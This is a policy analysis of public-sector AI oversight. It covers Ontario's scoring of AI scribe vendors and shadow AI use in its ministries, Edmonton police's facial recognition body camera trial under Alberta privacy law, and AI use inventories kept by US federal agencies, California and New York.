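| Criterion | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
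| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Business, including price and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Independent security report | 20 | 7 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

To win approval, a bidder needed 371 points, which is 70% of the total. It did not need a minimum on any single criterion. Suppose a bidder scored zero for accuracy, system security controls and bias controls, and full marks for everything else:

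530 − 20 − 63 − 10 = 437

That is 66 points above the pass mark. The 63 points leave out two security items that have their own rows in the table, the independent report and the threat and privacy assessments. The whole security section was worth 93 points, and a bidder with zero for all of it would still have passed:

530 − 20 − 93 − 10 = 407

Domestic presence, by contrast, was worth 159 of the 530 points. It covered matters such as a vendor's ownership, local partnerships and the location of its headquarters. A company with no connection to Ontario would have needed all 371 of the other points to reach the pass mark, even if its scribe was excellent, whereas a scribe that wrote useless notes could qualify comfortably.

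Being based in Toronto does not make a company's AI scribe more accurate at transcribing drug names, though a province may have good reasons to favour local firms.

Approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy, and the auditors do not report that any scored zero. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It replied that the weighting is appropriate when the first stage's mandatory requirements are considered alongside the scored ones. That answer is weakened because bidders passed the first stage by declaring that they complied, and nobody verified it.

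Much of the process also relied on vendors' declarations. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no independent security report or certificate, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment. The rules let bidders give a date for sending such documents later. They also let vendors simply declare that patients' data stayed in Canada. Vendors had to describe their procedures for addressing bias, such as scribe errors caused by a patient's accent, but did not have to show test results.

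Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, think the need for independent verification matters more than the fabricated content that made the headlines. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they call such verification the most important of the auditor's recommendations. They also mention an approved vendor that, according to the Investigative Journalism Foundation, advertised with testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

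### A list that nobody has to use

A better test would not have solved the problem, because the list is optional. Hospitals, clinics and individual clinicians may buy a scribe from any vendor, including one that failed Supply Ontario's test or never took it. The province has almost no leverage over those vendors.

The law requires no other check before doctors use these tools. A participant in a June 2026 meeting observed that scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices (C.D. Howe Institute, *Scaling Up*, 2026). England went further in April 2025, when its National Health Service told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes that the vendor had registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Manufacturers largely certify devices in this lowest-risk class themselves, so the English rule also relies on vendors' own claims, but it applies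 to every scribe the health service uses.

Most clinics would probably rather pick from a list than do their own research, so even an optional list can do good if it is reliable, and does some harm if it is not. Raza and Spithoff recall that the province assured doctors that approved scribes met its requirements for clinical functions, privacy and secure storage. A doctor who believed this had less reason to press the vendor on those points.

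### Whether a doctor's review is enough

In the province's defence, all these errors arose in testing, and the auditors report no patient harmed by a wrong note. But the auditors were not looking for such harm. They reviewed the bids and the scoring, and did not sample notes from clinics. Testing before purchase is meant to keep faulty products away from patients, yet these products passed the scoring even though the evaluators had found their faults.

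A stronger defence is that the risk is manageable if the buyer is disciplined and a human reviews the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute takes this position in its summary of the meeting. The participants, many of them from drug companies, insurers and health organisations, generally thought that Canada risked more by investing too little in healthcare AI than by adopting it widely with safeguards.

There was some evidence that AI scribes help clinicians. Canada Health Infoway, a national body for digital health, ran a program that offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free scribe for a year. More than 6,000 signed up within two days. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated the tool as valuable, about 80% reported a significant drop in mental effort and roughly three-quarters said they saved time. About a fifth of those who saved time, or around 15% of all the clinicians,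 used it to see or take on more patients. These results reflect the opinions of clinicians who were eager to get a scribe, and they do not measure whether the notes were accurate. Still, finishing paperwork earlier and looking at patients instead of a screen are real gains for doctors, and they would lose these gains if a rule made clinics give up their scribes.

It is harder to say how much protection the doctor's review gives. Because she was in the room, she can check the note much better than officials can check a score they cannot reconstruct. If the note contains an examination she never did, she has a fair chance of spotting it. Omissions are harder to spot, because nothing in the note would remind her of, say, a missing remark about the patient's mood. Careful checking also takes up some of the time the scribe saves, so a busy doctor always has a reason to skim.

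Infoway's program had supported more than 11.5 million patient visits by the time of the meeting, so even rare errors could affect many patients. If doctors missed a wrong drug in one of every 10,000 notes, a hypothetical rate, about 1,150 notes would have gone into the record with that error.

In Ontario, too, doctors were only advised to check the notes. The advice came from OntarioMD, one of the health bodies involved in the purchase, and AI scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had followed it. The Auditor General recommended making confirmation compulsory. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to working out with vendors whether this is feasible in future purchases. A confirmation click would at least interrupt the doctor, though it would not prove that anybody had read the note.

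Better purchasing, the other half of the argument, looks achievable. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases and will require the results of bias tests. All its scribe contracts now require an independent security report every year. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations, but these cannot be very hard to arrange, since Infoway's program had already included them along with vendor testing. Supply Ontario's changes don't affect clinics that buy elsewhere.

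In theory, patients also have some say over whether a scribe is used. But one participant in the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked not to have a scribe in the room.

### Unapproved AI inside the ministries

Ontario's ministries have a binding Directive, but auditors found problems there too, which complicates a simple account of weak oversight. The auditors examined a service that will use facial recognition to check people's identity before they use government websites. The Directive calls for tests with representative data. In one of its two test reports, the vendor described its group of 214 people as "too small", and the other report covered only two age groups. The ministry in charge had not challenged either report. The ministry says it has since planned a gradual launch with more diverse testers and an in-person alternative.

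The auditors also measured shadow AI, AI tools that staff use at work without their organisation's approval. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website the province had approved. It keeps what staff type inside a protected environment if they sign in properly. Between April and August 2025, it accounted for about 6% of staff use of generative AI websites. The rest was on popular sites without that protection.

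The figures come from Microsoft Defender, a security program that scans the government's network and gives each website a safety score from zero to ten. It recorded visits by 12,000 staff to about 400 AI-related websites, 244 of which scored five or lower. The ministry had left many such sites open to staff. When the federal government and British Columbia blocked one AI website over privacy concerns in February 2025, Ontario warned its staff about the site and blocked it the following month.

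The province had offered a voluntary course on responsible AI use since January 2024. By August 2025, 1,800 of its 55,000 staff, or 3%, had completed it.

The 94% is a share of use, not of people; the 12,000 visitors were about a fifth of the workforce. It also does not show how often staff disclosed confidential information. Asking a chatbot to shorten a public speech and pasting in a stranger's medical history both count as unapproved use. The ministry could see which sites staff visited and how much data they sent, but it had no controls to monitor whether they were uploading personal information. The auditors could therefore establish that staff were able to upload such information, but not what they had uploaded.

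The count is also too low in one way, since a scan of the government's network would miss an official who uses her own phone.

The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot Chat has reached about 23,000 users a month. The Auditor General has not verified these claims. The user count also measures something different from the 6%, because staff can use the approved tool every month and still do most of their work on another one.

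These findings suggest that a binding rule is not enough, but the rule did affect what the auditors could uncover. They could compare the identity service with the Directive's requirements and list where it fell short. They could also count visits to AI websites, because government staff share a monitored network. An auditor examining Ontario's family doctors would have no AI directive to measure them against and thousands of separate computer systems to inspect. Participants in the C.D. Howe meeting could not say how much AI use in healthcare happens outside approved channels.

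One case did surface, at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. A former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting where people discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The privacy commissioner's office received a breach report that December. If the tool had only stored the recording, quite possibly nobody would have noticed.

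## Facial recognition on Edmonton police body cameras

The Edmonton Police Service, which serves Alberta's capital, disclosed its own trial of facial recognition on body cameras at a press conference on 2 December 2025, the day before the trial began. Within a week it was international news. Alberta's privacy commissioner objected almost immediately, but the trial went ahead.

### How the trial worked

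About 50 officers wore the cameras, which came from Axon, the American company that makes the Taser. According to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, the watchlist included 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape, and another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. The police planned to run the trial until the end of December, in daylight only.

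The system was supposed to match faces only when an officer switched the camera from passive to active recording to investigate something or answer a call. According to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, it compared the face of everyone within 13 feet (about four metres) with mugshots the police already held. The officer on the street got no alert. Colleagues trained in facial recognition checked the possible matches later, at the station.

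The police said they would delete images that matched nobody. After the test, they would also delete the still images used for matching but keep the original video under their normal rules (Global News, *‘Need to do things differently’*, 2026).

This was much more careful than what happened in Fargo. Officers did not see the matches, so a false match should not have led to anyone being stopped. But the cameras still scanned people who had nothing to do with the call, such as a neighbour who came outside to see why the police were there.

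In 2019, Axon stopped work on putting facial recognition in its cameras after its ethics board judged the technology too unreliable. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, described the Edmonton pilot as "early-stage field research" outside the United States. Barry Friedman, a law professor who used to chair the ethics board, told the Associated Press that a pilot was a great idea, but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He said Axon had simply "found an agency willing to go ahead".

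### Whether the police had to wait

Alberta's *Protection of Privacy Act* (2024) covers the province's public bodies, including municipal police. A regulation lists the circumstances in which a public body must prepare a privacy impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks and how the body will reduce them. Some of these assessments must go to the Information and Privacy Commissioner, Diane McLeod. She received Edmonton's on 2 December, the day of the press conference.

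According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police argued that section 7 of the regulation required the "submission" of an assessment but did not require them to wait for feedback before starting a proof of concept. McLeod replied that there is "no exception in the act for pilots", and that the law applies whenever a public body collects, uses or discloses personal information.

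These arguments partly address different questions. By sending an assessment, the police had accepted that the Act applied to their pilot, but they denied that they had to wait for an answer. The Act's wording gives them some support. According to *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Process Update* (2026), a notice from the commissioner's office (OIPC of Alberta), Alberta's health privacy law requires clinics and hospitals to submit assessments "before implementing" a new system, but section 26 of the *Protection of Privacy Act* does not include that phrase.

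The purpose of the assessment, however, suggests that it should come before the cameras are turned on. A public body has to identify risks and develop safeguards, which is of limited use afterward. The OIPC of Alberta's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Template and Completion Guide (POPA)* describes a "project" as something that a public body "plans to implement". But the form also includes a question about whether the project is already running, so the office evidently expects some assessments to arrive late.

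Since October 2024, the commissioner's office has responded to assessments with a closing letter containing comments and recommendations, rather than accepting or rejecting them. It changed the process because growing submissions had created a backlog. News coverage often described the police as lacking the commissioner's approval, but the office no longer gave approvals. McLeod warned at the outset that the pilot might end before she finished her review.

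The police could have given McLeod more time. The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, had reviewed the project in September 2025, more than two months before the assessment reached her. However, some of the official help came late. McLeod's office published its template for these assessments only in March 2026, and was then still developing a tool for the additional algorithmic assessment it expects for automated systems. It told public bodies to use industry guidelines in the meantime.

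### What the commissioner can order

McLeod's comments on an assessment are advice, which the police can decline. She also has real powers under the Act. She can investigate without waiting for a complaint and demand records, and she can order a public body to:

- perform a duty under the Act or its regulations;
- stop collecting, using or disclosing personal information in breach of Part 1, which contains the rules on collection and use;
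- destroy personal information that it collected in breach of the Act.

The duty to prepare an assessment is in Part 4. So even if McLeod is right that the police should have waited, not waiting would probably not be enough for her to order them to stop. She would have to find that the collection itself broke Part 1, which allows public bodies to collect personal information "for the purposes of law enforcement". The Act doesn't settle whether scanning bystanders to test a camera counts as law enforcement.

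Orders also take effect slowly. A public body has 45 business days to ask a court to review an order, and its head must not take any steps to comply until that period ends. If the body goes to court, the order is suspended until the case and any appeal are over. The facial recognition trial was due to last about 19 working days. If McLeod had issued an order on the first morning, the police would not have had to obey it until early February, more than a month after the trial was due to end.

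A complaint from a member of the public would take longer. The person must first complain to the police and give them 30 business days to respond. The commissioner then has up to 180 business days to complete an inquiry, and the police have their 45 days after that. The total is 255 business days, or about a year, and the commissioner can extend the inquiry by another 180.

The complainant also has to believe that the police collected her own information. The Act generally requires a public body to tell people when it intends to put their information into an automated system. But this duty does not appear to cover information collected for law enforcement, so a passer-by whose face matched nobody might never know that the police had collected her information.

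The Act allows fines of up to $750,000 for an organisation that knowingly collects personal information in breach of Part 1 or disobeys an order. Starting a project before the commissioner has reviewed the assessment is not a listed offence.

McLeod has said the new law also lacks some rights she recommended, including the rights to object to automated systems and to appeal. The province told Global News that existing privacy law, criminal law, the courts and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms are sufficient, and that police services decide for themselves "whether and how to test or use new technologies".

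### What the records showed

In December Axon had declined to say whose software did the matching. In April 2026 CBC News identified the supplier as Corsight AI, an Israeli company, from documents and emails it had obtained. Essex Police in England had also used Corsight's model, and had paused its deployments after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The company has also received a mark of trust from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment. Neither fact is strong evidence of how the model performs on a moving camera in an Edmonton winter.

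The records also showed that a "critical fault" stopped all matching for a week. The police asked for a three-week extension into January, and it is unclear whether they got one. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) adds that the documents included language that could allow the police to share sensitive data.

In their own assessment, the police acknowledged that the Charter limits how they may collect biometric information, but believed they could lawfully use facial recognition on body cameras under strict controls. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and a former lawyer in the justice system, argues that the trial had no legal basis. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes her calling it probably the "most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had observed in Canada. Ben Henderson, who chairs the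 police commission, disagrees that the trial lacked a legal basis. He said the commission had not objected because the trial was only a proof of concept, meant to collect data for further assessment.

That data has yet to appear. Henderson said he expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action, and in mid-April McLeod was still reviewing the assessment, more than four months after receiving it. No report from either seems to have become public since. (The force was in the news again in October, when Boothby (2026), in *Edmonton police using AI tool to monitor public's social media*, reported on its use of software that monitors what residents write online.)

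A useful report would have to include the number of faces scanned and the number of wrong matches, because a small error rate can produce many errors when the watchlist is long. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Each passing face is compared with about 7,065 people, so the chance of at least one wrong match is about 0.7%. If the cameras scanned 10,000 faces, they would produce about 70 wrong matches. If 20 of the people scanned were on the list and the software found them all, nearly four in five matches would still be wrong. The error rate and the numbers of people scanned are hypothetical, and trained reviewers would catch some of the errors. But if the police ever give officers live alerts, as they have suggested they might, an officer at a tense call will not have time to wait for a reviewer to check the match.

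### The national force and Clearview AI

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, has already faced a similar dispute. In a special report to Parliament in June 2021, the federal Privacy Commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the federal Privacy Act by using Clearview AI, whose software West Fargo's police also used. The commissioner reasoned that Clearview had gathered its pictures unlawfully, so the RCMP could not lawfully collect personal information from it. He also found serious gaps in how the force tracked and assessed new technologies. The RCMP disputed that it had broken the law but agreed to follow his recommendations.

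That year the RCMP set up the National Technology Onboarding Program, a central unit that reviews new investigative tools for legal, privacy and ethical problems before officers use them. Federal institutions must also send privacy impact assessments to the commissioner before they implement a program, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Expectations OPCs Guide to the Privacy Impact Assessment Process* (2023). The Department of Justice told Global News that federal police must also follow the Treasury Board's digital policy. The federal directive on automated decisions comes under that policy.

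Axon also won the contract to supply the RCMP's body cameras. If the RCMP wanted to try the same feature, it would face an internal review and a clearer duty to send its assessment first. Alberta's Act would not apply even to RCMP officers working in Alberta, because it excludes federal agencies.

The federal commissioner is weaker than McLeod in another respect, however, because he can only make recommendations to the RCMP and cannot order it to stop. The onboarding program is part of the force it reviews. And a duty to submit an assessment first does little if the force ignores it. In August 2022 the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told a parliamentary committee that the RCMP had not consulted his office about spyware it had used for years on suspects' phones. He had learned of it from the media. The episode shows that the national force could also leave its watchdog uninformed,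 though it is not a fair test of the onboarding program, which did not exist when the RCMP started using the spyware.

The RCMP's process is probably better at catching bad ideas early, because someone inside the force now has the job of looking for them, but it is not clearly better at stopping a project the force has decided to pursue.

### Pilots that start before review

At least once before, in early 2022, Edmonton's police had started using facial recognition while their privacy assessment was still under review, according to IAPP's *Edmonton police using facial recognition software to help identify criminal suspects*. They used a product called NeoFace Reveal to match still images from investigations against mugshots. In an earlier case in Calgary, the previous commissioner, Jill Clayton, asked for an assessment of police body cameras and had not received one when she opened an investigation.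 Global News' *Calgary police use of new technologies being probed* reported that the investigation would not delay the cameras. The problem extends beyond Alberta. In June 2026, police in Western Australia launched a trial of live facial recognition from a van without consulting the state's privacy commissioner, McConvey (2026) reported in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*.

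There is a decent case for letting pilots start quickly. Laboratory tests cannot show how well a camera works in Edmonton's cold and low winter sun, and a month-long trial without alerts is a fairly safe way to find out. If every small test had to wait for an office with a backlog, some police forces would skip testing and buy the finished product on the vendor's word. But a force that has trained its officers and run a pilot has more reason to continue, and people scanned in a test lose as much privacy as those scanned in ordinary use.

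A lack of attention does not explain what happened in December 2025, because journalists, academics and the regulator were all paying attention by the first week. The regulator had power over the police, but she lacked time and could not pause a project while she reviewed it. Attention helped later, when CBC's reporting revealed the name of the software supplier and the week-long fault, and it may still affect whether there is a second trial.

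But all this attention depended on the police announcing the trial. In 2020 they had been less open. The public did not learn that some of the force's employees had used Clearview AI until a data breach exposed the company's client list, as Clayton said in the OIPC of Alberta's *Commissioner Comments on Edmonton Police Service’s Use of Clearview AI’s Facial Recognition* (2020).

Alberta could fix much of the timing problem by requiring police to submit an assessment a fixed period before a pilot, perhaps 60 days, and letting them begin if the commissioner did not object in that time. Edmonton could have met that deadline by sending its assessment to McLeod when its police commission reviewed the project in September. The commissioner would need enough staff to read the assessments in time, and the power to pause the riskiest projects without waiting months whenever a police force went to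 court.

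## AI inventories in the United States: federal agencies, states and cities

The public knew about Edmonton's trial because the police chose to announce it. In the United States, most federal agencies have to list their AI uses every year, and some states have a similar rule for their own agencies. Cities and counties usually have no such requirement.

### The federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' spending and management, sets the rules for their use of AI, mainly in Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21. The memo covers almost the whole executive branch, including independent regulators. Intelligence agencies are exempt from its main safeguards, and the Defense Department need not list its individual uses. The memo governs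 only federal agencies' own use of AI, and its definition of an agency excludes the District of Columbia government.

An agency must publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. It has heavier duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including deciding who gets a benefit, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. For high-impact systems, the agency must:

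- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and harmful effects;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the system.

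Agencies can avoid these duties in several ways. An official can explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a system on the presumed list does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The waiver does not need OMB's permission, but the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which can conflict with the job of enforcing these requirements.

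Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. A later memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals with ideological bias in the language models that agencies buy. In August 2026 the government's personnel office was still telling agencies how to apply the high-impact test.

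### When a score is a "principal basis"

Most disputes about the federal rules concern the phrase "principal basis". The memo presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. But the personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants generally is not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). The office reasoned that the software's output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, examines the logic and then adopts the result. Adam Starr, the office's chief information officer, said that overly cautious agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

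An official who does all that checking may well be making her own decision, but she has the same reason to skim as a busy doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job and still fall outside the safeguards. Canada's federal directive avoids this problem because it covers any score or recommendation that an officer uses in deciding.

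Agencies have used the phrase often. In the 2025 inventory, they listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies decided are not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

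Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories, matching more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the uses that agencies had flagged under the Biden administration's broader test, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For over half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label. Agencies have therefore not abandoned the category, though the comparison omits uses that they renamed or never listed.

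The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, left a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans off its AI inventory. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, then found the pilot. Managers told the inspector general that it was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and although a certified pilot can skip the safeguards, the agency still has to list it.

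The agency is not well known for its AI, but the inspector general, Congress's audit office and a House committee all examined its AI reporting in the same year. They did not need a complaint from outside the agency to do so, which makes this patrol oversight. Few counties have anything comparable for software.

### Counting federal AI

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives this as a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings gives a 69% increase. Both use the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024, and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130 uses that year.

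Neither growth rate measures the spread of AI very well. NASA's count went from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was mainly because the agency had started including research and development. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify that they use many ordinary commercial products instead of listing them individually, unless a use is high-impact.

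More seriously, the inventory does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Reporters and legislators watched that team more closely than almost any other part of the government, so prominent users of AI can be missing from the inventory too.

Agencies labelled 445 uses, or 12% of the total, as high-impact. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. As with Canada's register, an incomplete entry does not prove that the system is unsafe.

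Some agencies improved their entries around the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft assistants at one laboratory, which may well be correct for general office software. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered FedScoop's questions nor posted an update.

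Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Agencies probably have little need for waivers while they can decide that a system is not high-impact.

### How California found nothing

A 2023 California law, AB 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". For the first inventory, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 state agencies responded, and none reported any such systems.

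This was hard to believe. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would commit more crimes, and had used predictive technology to deny 600,000 people unemployment benefits. The prison and unemployment agencies had both answered the survey.

A narrow definition does not explain the result. The law covers software that either takes the place of an official's judgment or is there to "assist" it, if the decision has legal or comparably serious consequences for somebody. Its examples are decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The word "assist" makes the definition wider than the federal test, because a score can assist a decision without being its principal basis.

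The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), was published in June 2026 and used the same definition. It listed six systems in use: three in the prison system, two that monitor exams and detect AI-written work at the California State University, and one that looks for fraud in unemployment claims. Some of them should have been in the first report, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

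So the same words produced a count of zero one year and six the next. Each agency decides for itself whether its systems are high-risk, and the Department of Technology can advise it but does not overrule it. (New York City's law on hiring software leaves a similar judgment to employers.)

The department did more checking the second time, mostly of agencies that had reported a high-risk system. It interviewed them to confirm that the system met the definition. Six, including the transportation and finance departments, then decided that theirs did not and withdrew their entries. Agencies that had reported nothing could add a system later, but the department describes no interviews with them. Interviewing agencies that reported a system can correct those that were too cautious, but it will rarely catch an agency that carelessly left one out. Interviewing a random sample of the agencies that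 reported none would be a better check.

The department also adds to the confusion by treating the six examples in the law as the full set of categories and saying they leave out tax systems. The law introduces the examples with the word "including", which suggests the list is not complete. The examples also leave out unemployment benefits.

The entries are quite informative. One describes a tool that scores prisoners from 1 to 5 based on their criminal history, age and gender to predict whether they will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. People with a score of 5 cannot join certain community re-entry programs. The prison system can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who thinks it is wrong must appeal to the county that reported his criminal record. The first inventory contained nothing about this, though a prisoner's lawyer would want to know it.

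AB 302 does not cover the University of California, the legislature or the courts, and its definition of a state agency, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 302* (2023), names no city or county. But courts do use AI. Stocktonia (2026) reports that most of California's roughly 60 courts have policies on generative AI, and that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool that drafts orders and research memos.

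### Known programs missing from New York's list

New York State published its first AI inventory on 30 December 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any programs, 19 in total, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*. The list included Google Translate and companion robots for lonely older people.

The State Comptroller, an elected official who audits state government, reported in April 2025 that the state's AI policy, as it stood in late 2024, gave agencies inadequate guidance, and described their training as "non-existent". The auditors expected the coming inventory to miss some uses. The state's technology office had revised the policy in March 2025 in response to the findings, but the inventory still missed some.

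Reporters at New York Focus compared the inventory with programs already public. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed two AI tools but not the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. The State Police did not appear, although contract records show it uses Dataminr, a service that scans for threats. The inventory also left out software that a contractor of the children's services agency uses to monitor and train caseworkers.

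Some of these omissions may be lawful. Agencies can ask the state to withhold a program for privacy or safety reasons, and the inventory excludes purely internal tools. Dru Rai, the technology office's director, guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be" but did not know why. The office had not independently validated the entries. Readers therefore can't tell whether the state withheld a missing program or an agency forgot to report it.

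New York's rule applies to some local offices, such as county social services departments that work closely with state agencies. At least seven of these departments use chatbots to handle calls about food aid and other benefits, but none of the chatbots were in the inventory. Onondaga County said it had not taken part in the 2025 round, though it had told a state agency about its chatbot and planned to take part in the next.

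In June 2026 the technology office narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies" but did not clarify whether bodies such as New York City's transit authority still have to report. It also dropped a requirement that some agencies assess risks jointly with the office. The Comptroller's audit had called for clearer guidance, which these changes seem to do little to provide. The state is due to publish the next inventory on 30 December 2026.

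### One screening tool in three offices

Suppose a vendor sells a program that reads benefit applications from people who cannot work and scores how likely each applicant is to be ineligible. An officer sees the score and makes the decision. Three offices buy the program: the federal Social Security Administration, for disability benefits; California's Employment Development Department, for state disability insurance; and a California county's welfare office, for general assistance, which is cash aid for poor adults.

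| | Federal agency | California state agency | California county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it list the program? | Yes | Yes, if it decides the program is high-risk | No |
| Must it test and assess it first? | Yes, if high-impact | Not under AB 302 | Not under AB 302 |
| Who classifies the program? | The agency, with a written reason if it rejects a presumed label | The agency | Nobody has to |
| Who can waive a safeguard? | The agency's chief AI officer | AB 302 sets no safeguards to waive | AB 302 does not apply |

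The federal agency starts with a presumption against it, because OMB's list includes decisions on benefits. It could still argue that the score is not a principal basis for the decision, since an officer reads every file. The agency could test this claim cheaply before deployment by having two groups of officers decide the same 1,000 flagged applications, one group with the score and the other without it. To take invented numbers, if the group with the score refused 700 applications and the other refused 500, the score would have led to about 200 extra refusals, each signed by a human. M-25-21 requires testing, but not this particular comparison.

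The state agency would find it harder to argue that the program falls outside the definition, because the score plainly assists the officer. But if the agency admits the program is covered, AB 302 only requires it to describe the program, its data and its safeguards. The law does not require the agency to have good safeguards or to end a bad program.

Neither rule requires the county to list the program. Its applicants still have constitutional and civil rights protections and can appeal a refusal, as they could in the other two offices. But an applicant can go through an appeal about her medical records or savings without learning that a score made the officer suspicious. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so even the federal applicant cannot enforce it herself. Her advantage is that a reporter, a lawyer or an inspector general can find the program on a list and ask about it.

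### What reaches cities and counties

States could close much of this gap, because cities and counties get their powers from state law. Texas went further than California in 2025 by passing Senate Bill 1964, which covers local governments as well as state agencies. It directs the state's information technology department to write a code of ethics and minimum standards for both. The strictest standards apply to systems that make a consequential decision or are a controlling factor in one, so a Texas county could try to argue, much like the federal agency, that the screening program is not a controlling factor.

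A New York City law, summarised in AGORA's *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. In November 2025 the city council unanimously passed a further package of bills, the GUARD Act, which City & State (2025) described as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of such tools.

The package would create an office to audit agencies' AI and investigate complaints from the public, and would set citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy and independent evaluation (New York City Council, 2025). The office would also assess tools before agencies use them (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 199*, 2024) and publish a list of those it has assessed. This is more independent than the federal arrangement, in which each agency's own staff review its systems. The list could still omit older tools that the office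 has not assessed.

Few other cities could afford such an office. Many rely instead on the GovAI Coalition, a voluntary network that San José, California, started in 2023 and that hundreds of public agencies have joined. It shares template policies and a standard form on which vendors describe how they trained and tested a product, so a county of 20,000 people can ask a vendor the same questions a large city asks. However, nobody checks whether members use the templates.

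### The case for leaving it to local democracy

Many people would say that cities do not need a state or federal inventory because they already have better oversight. Residents elect the council that approves the budget, and open meetings laws let them watch it do so. Public records laws let residents and reporters request software contracts. Many states also give cities home rule, the power to manage their own affairs without asking the legislature. A city can try something new, and others can copy it if it works, as Toronto did when it borrowed ideas from San José. A single state form might end that experimentation, and the federal experience is little evidence that more forms mean better safeguards.

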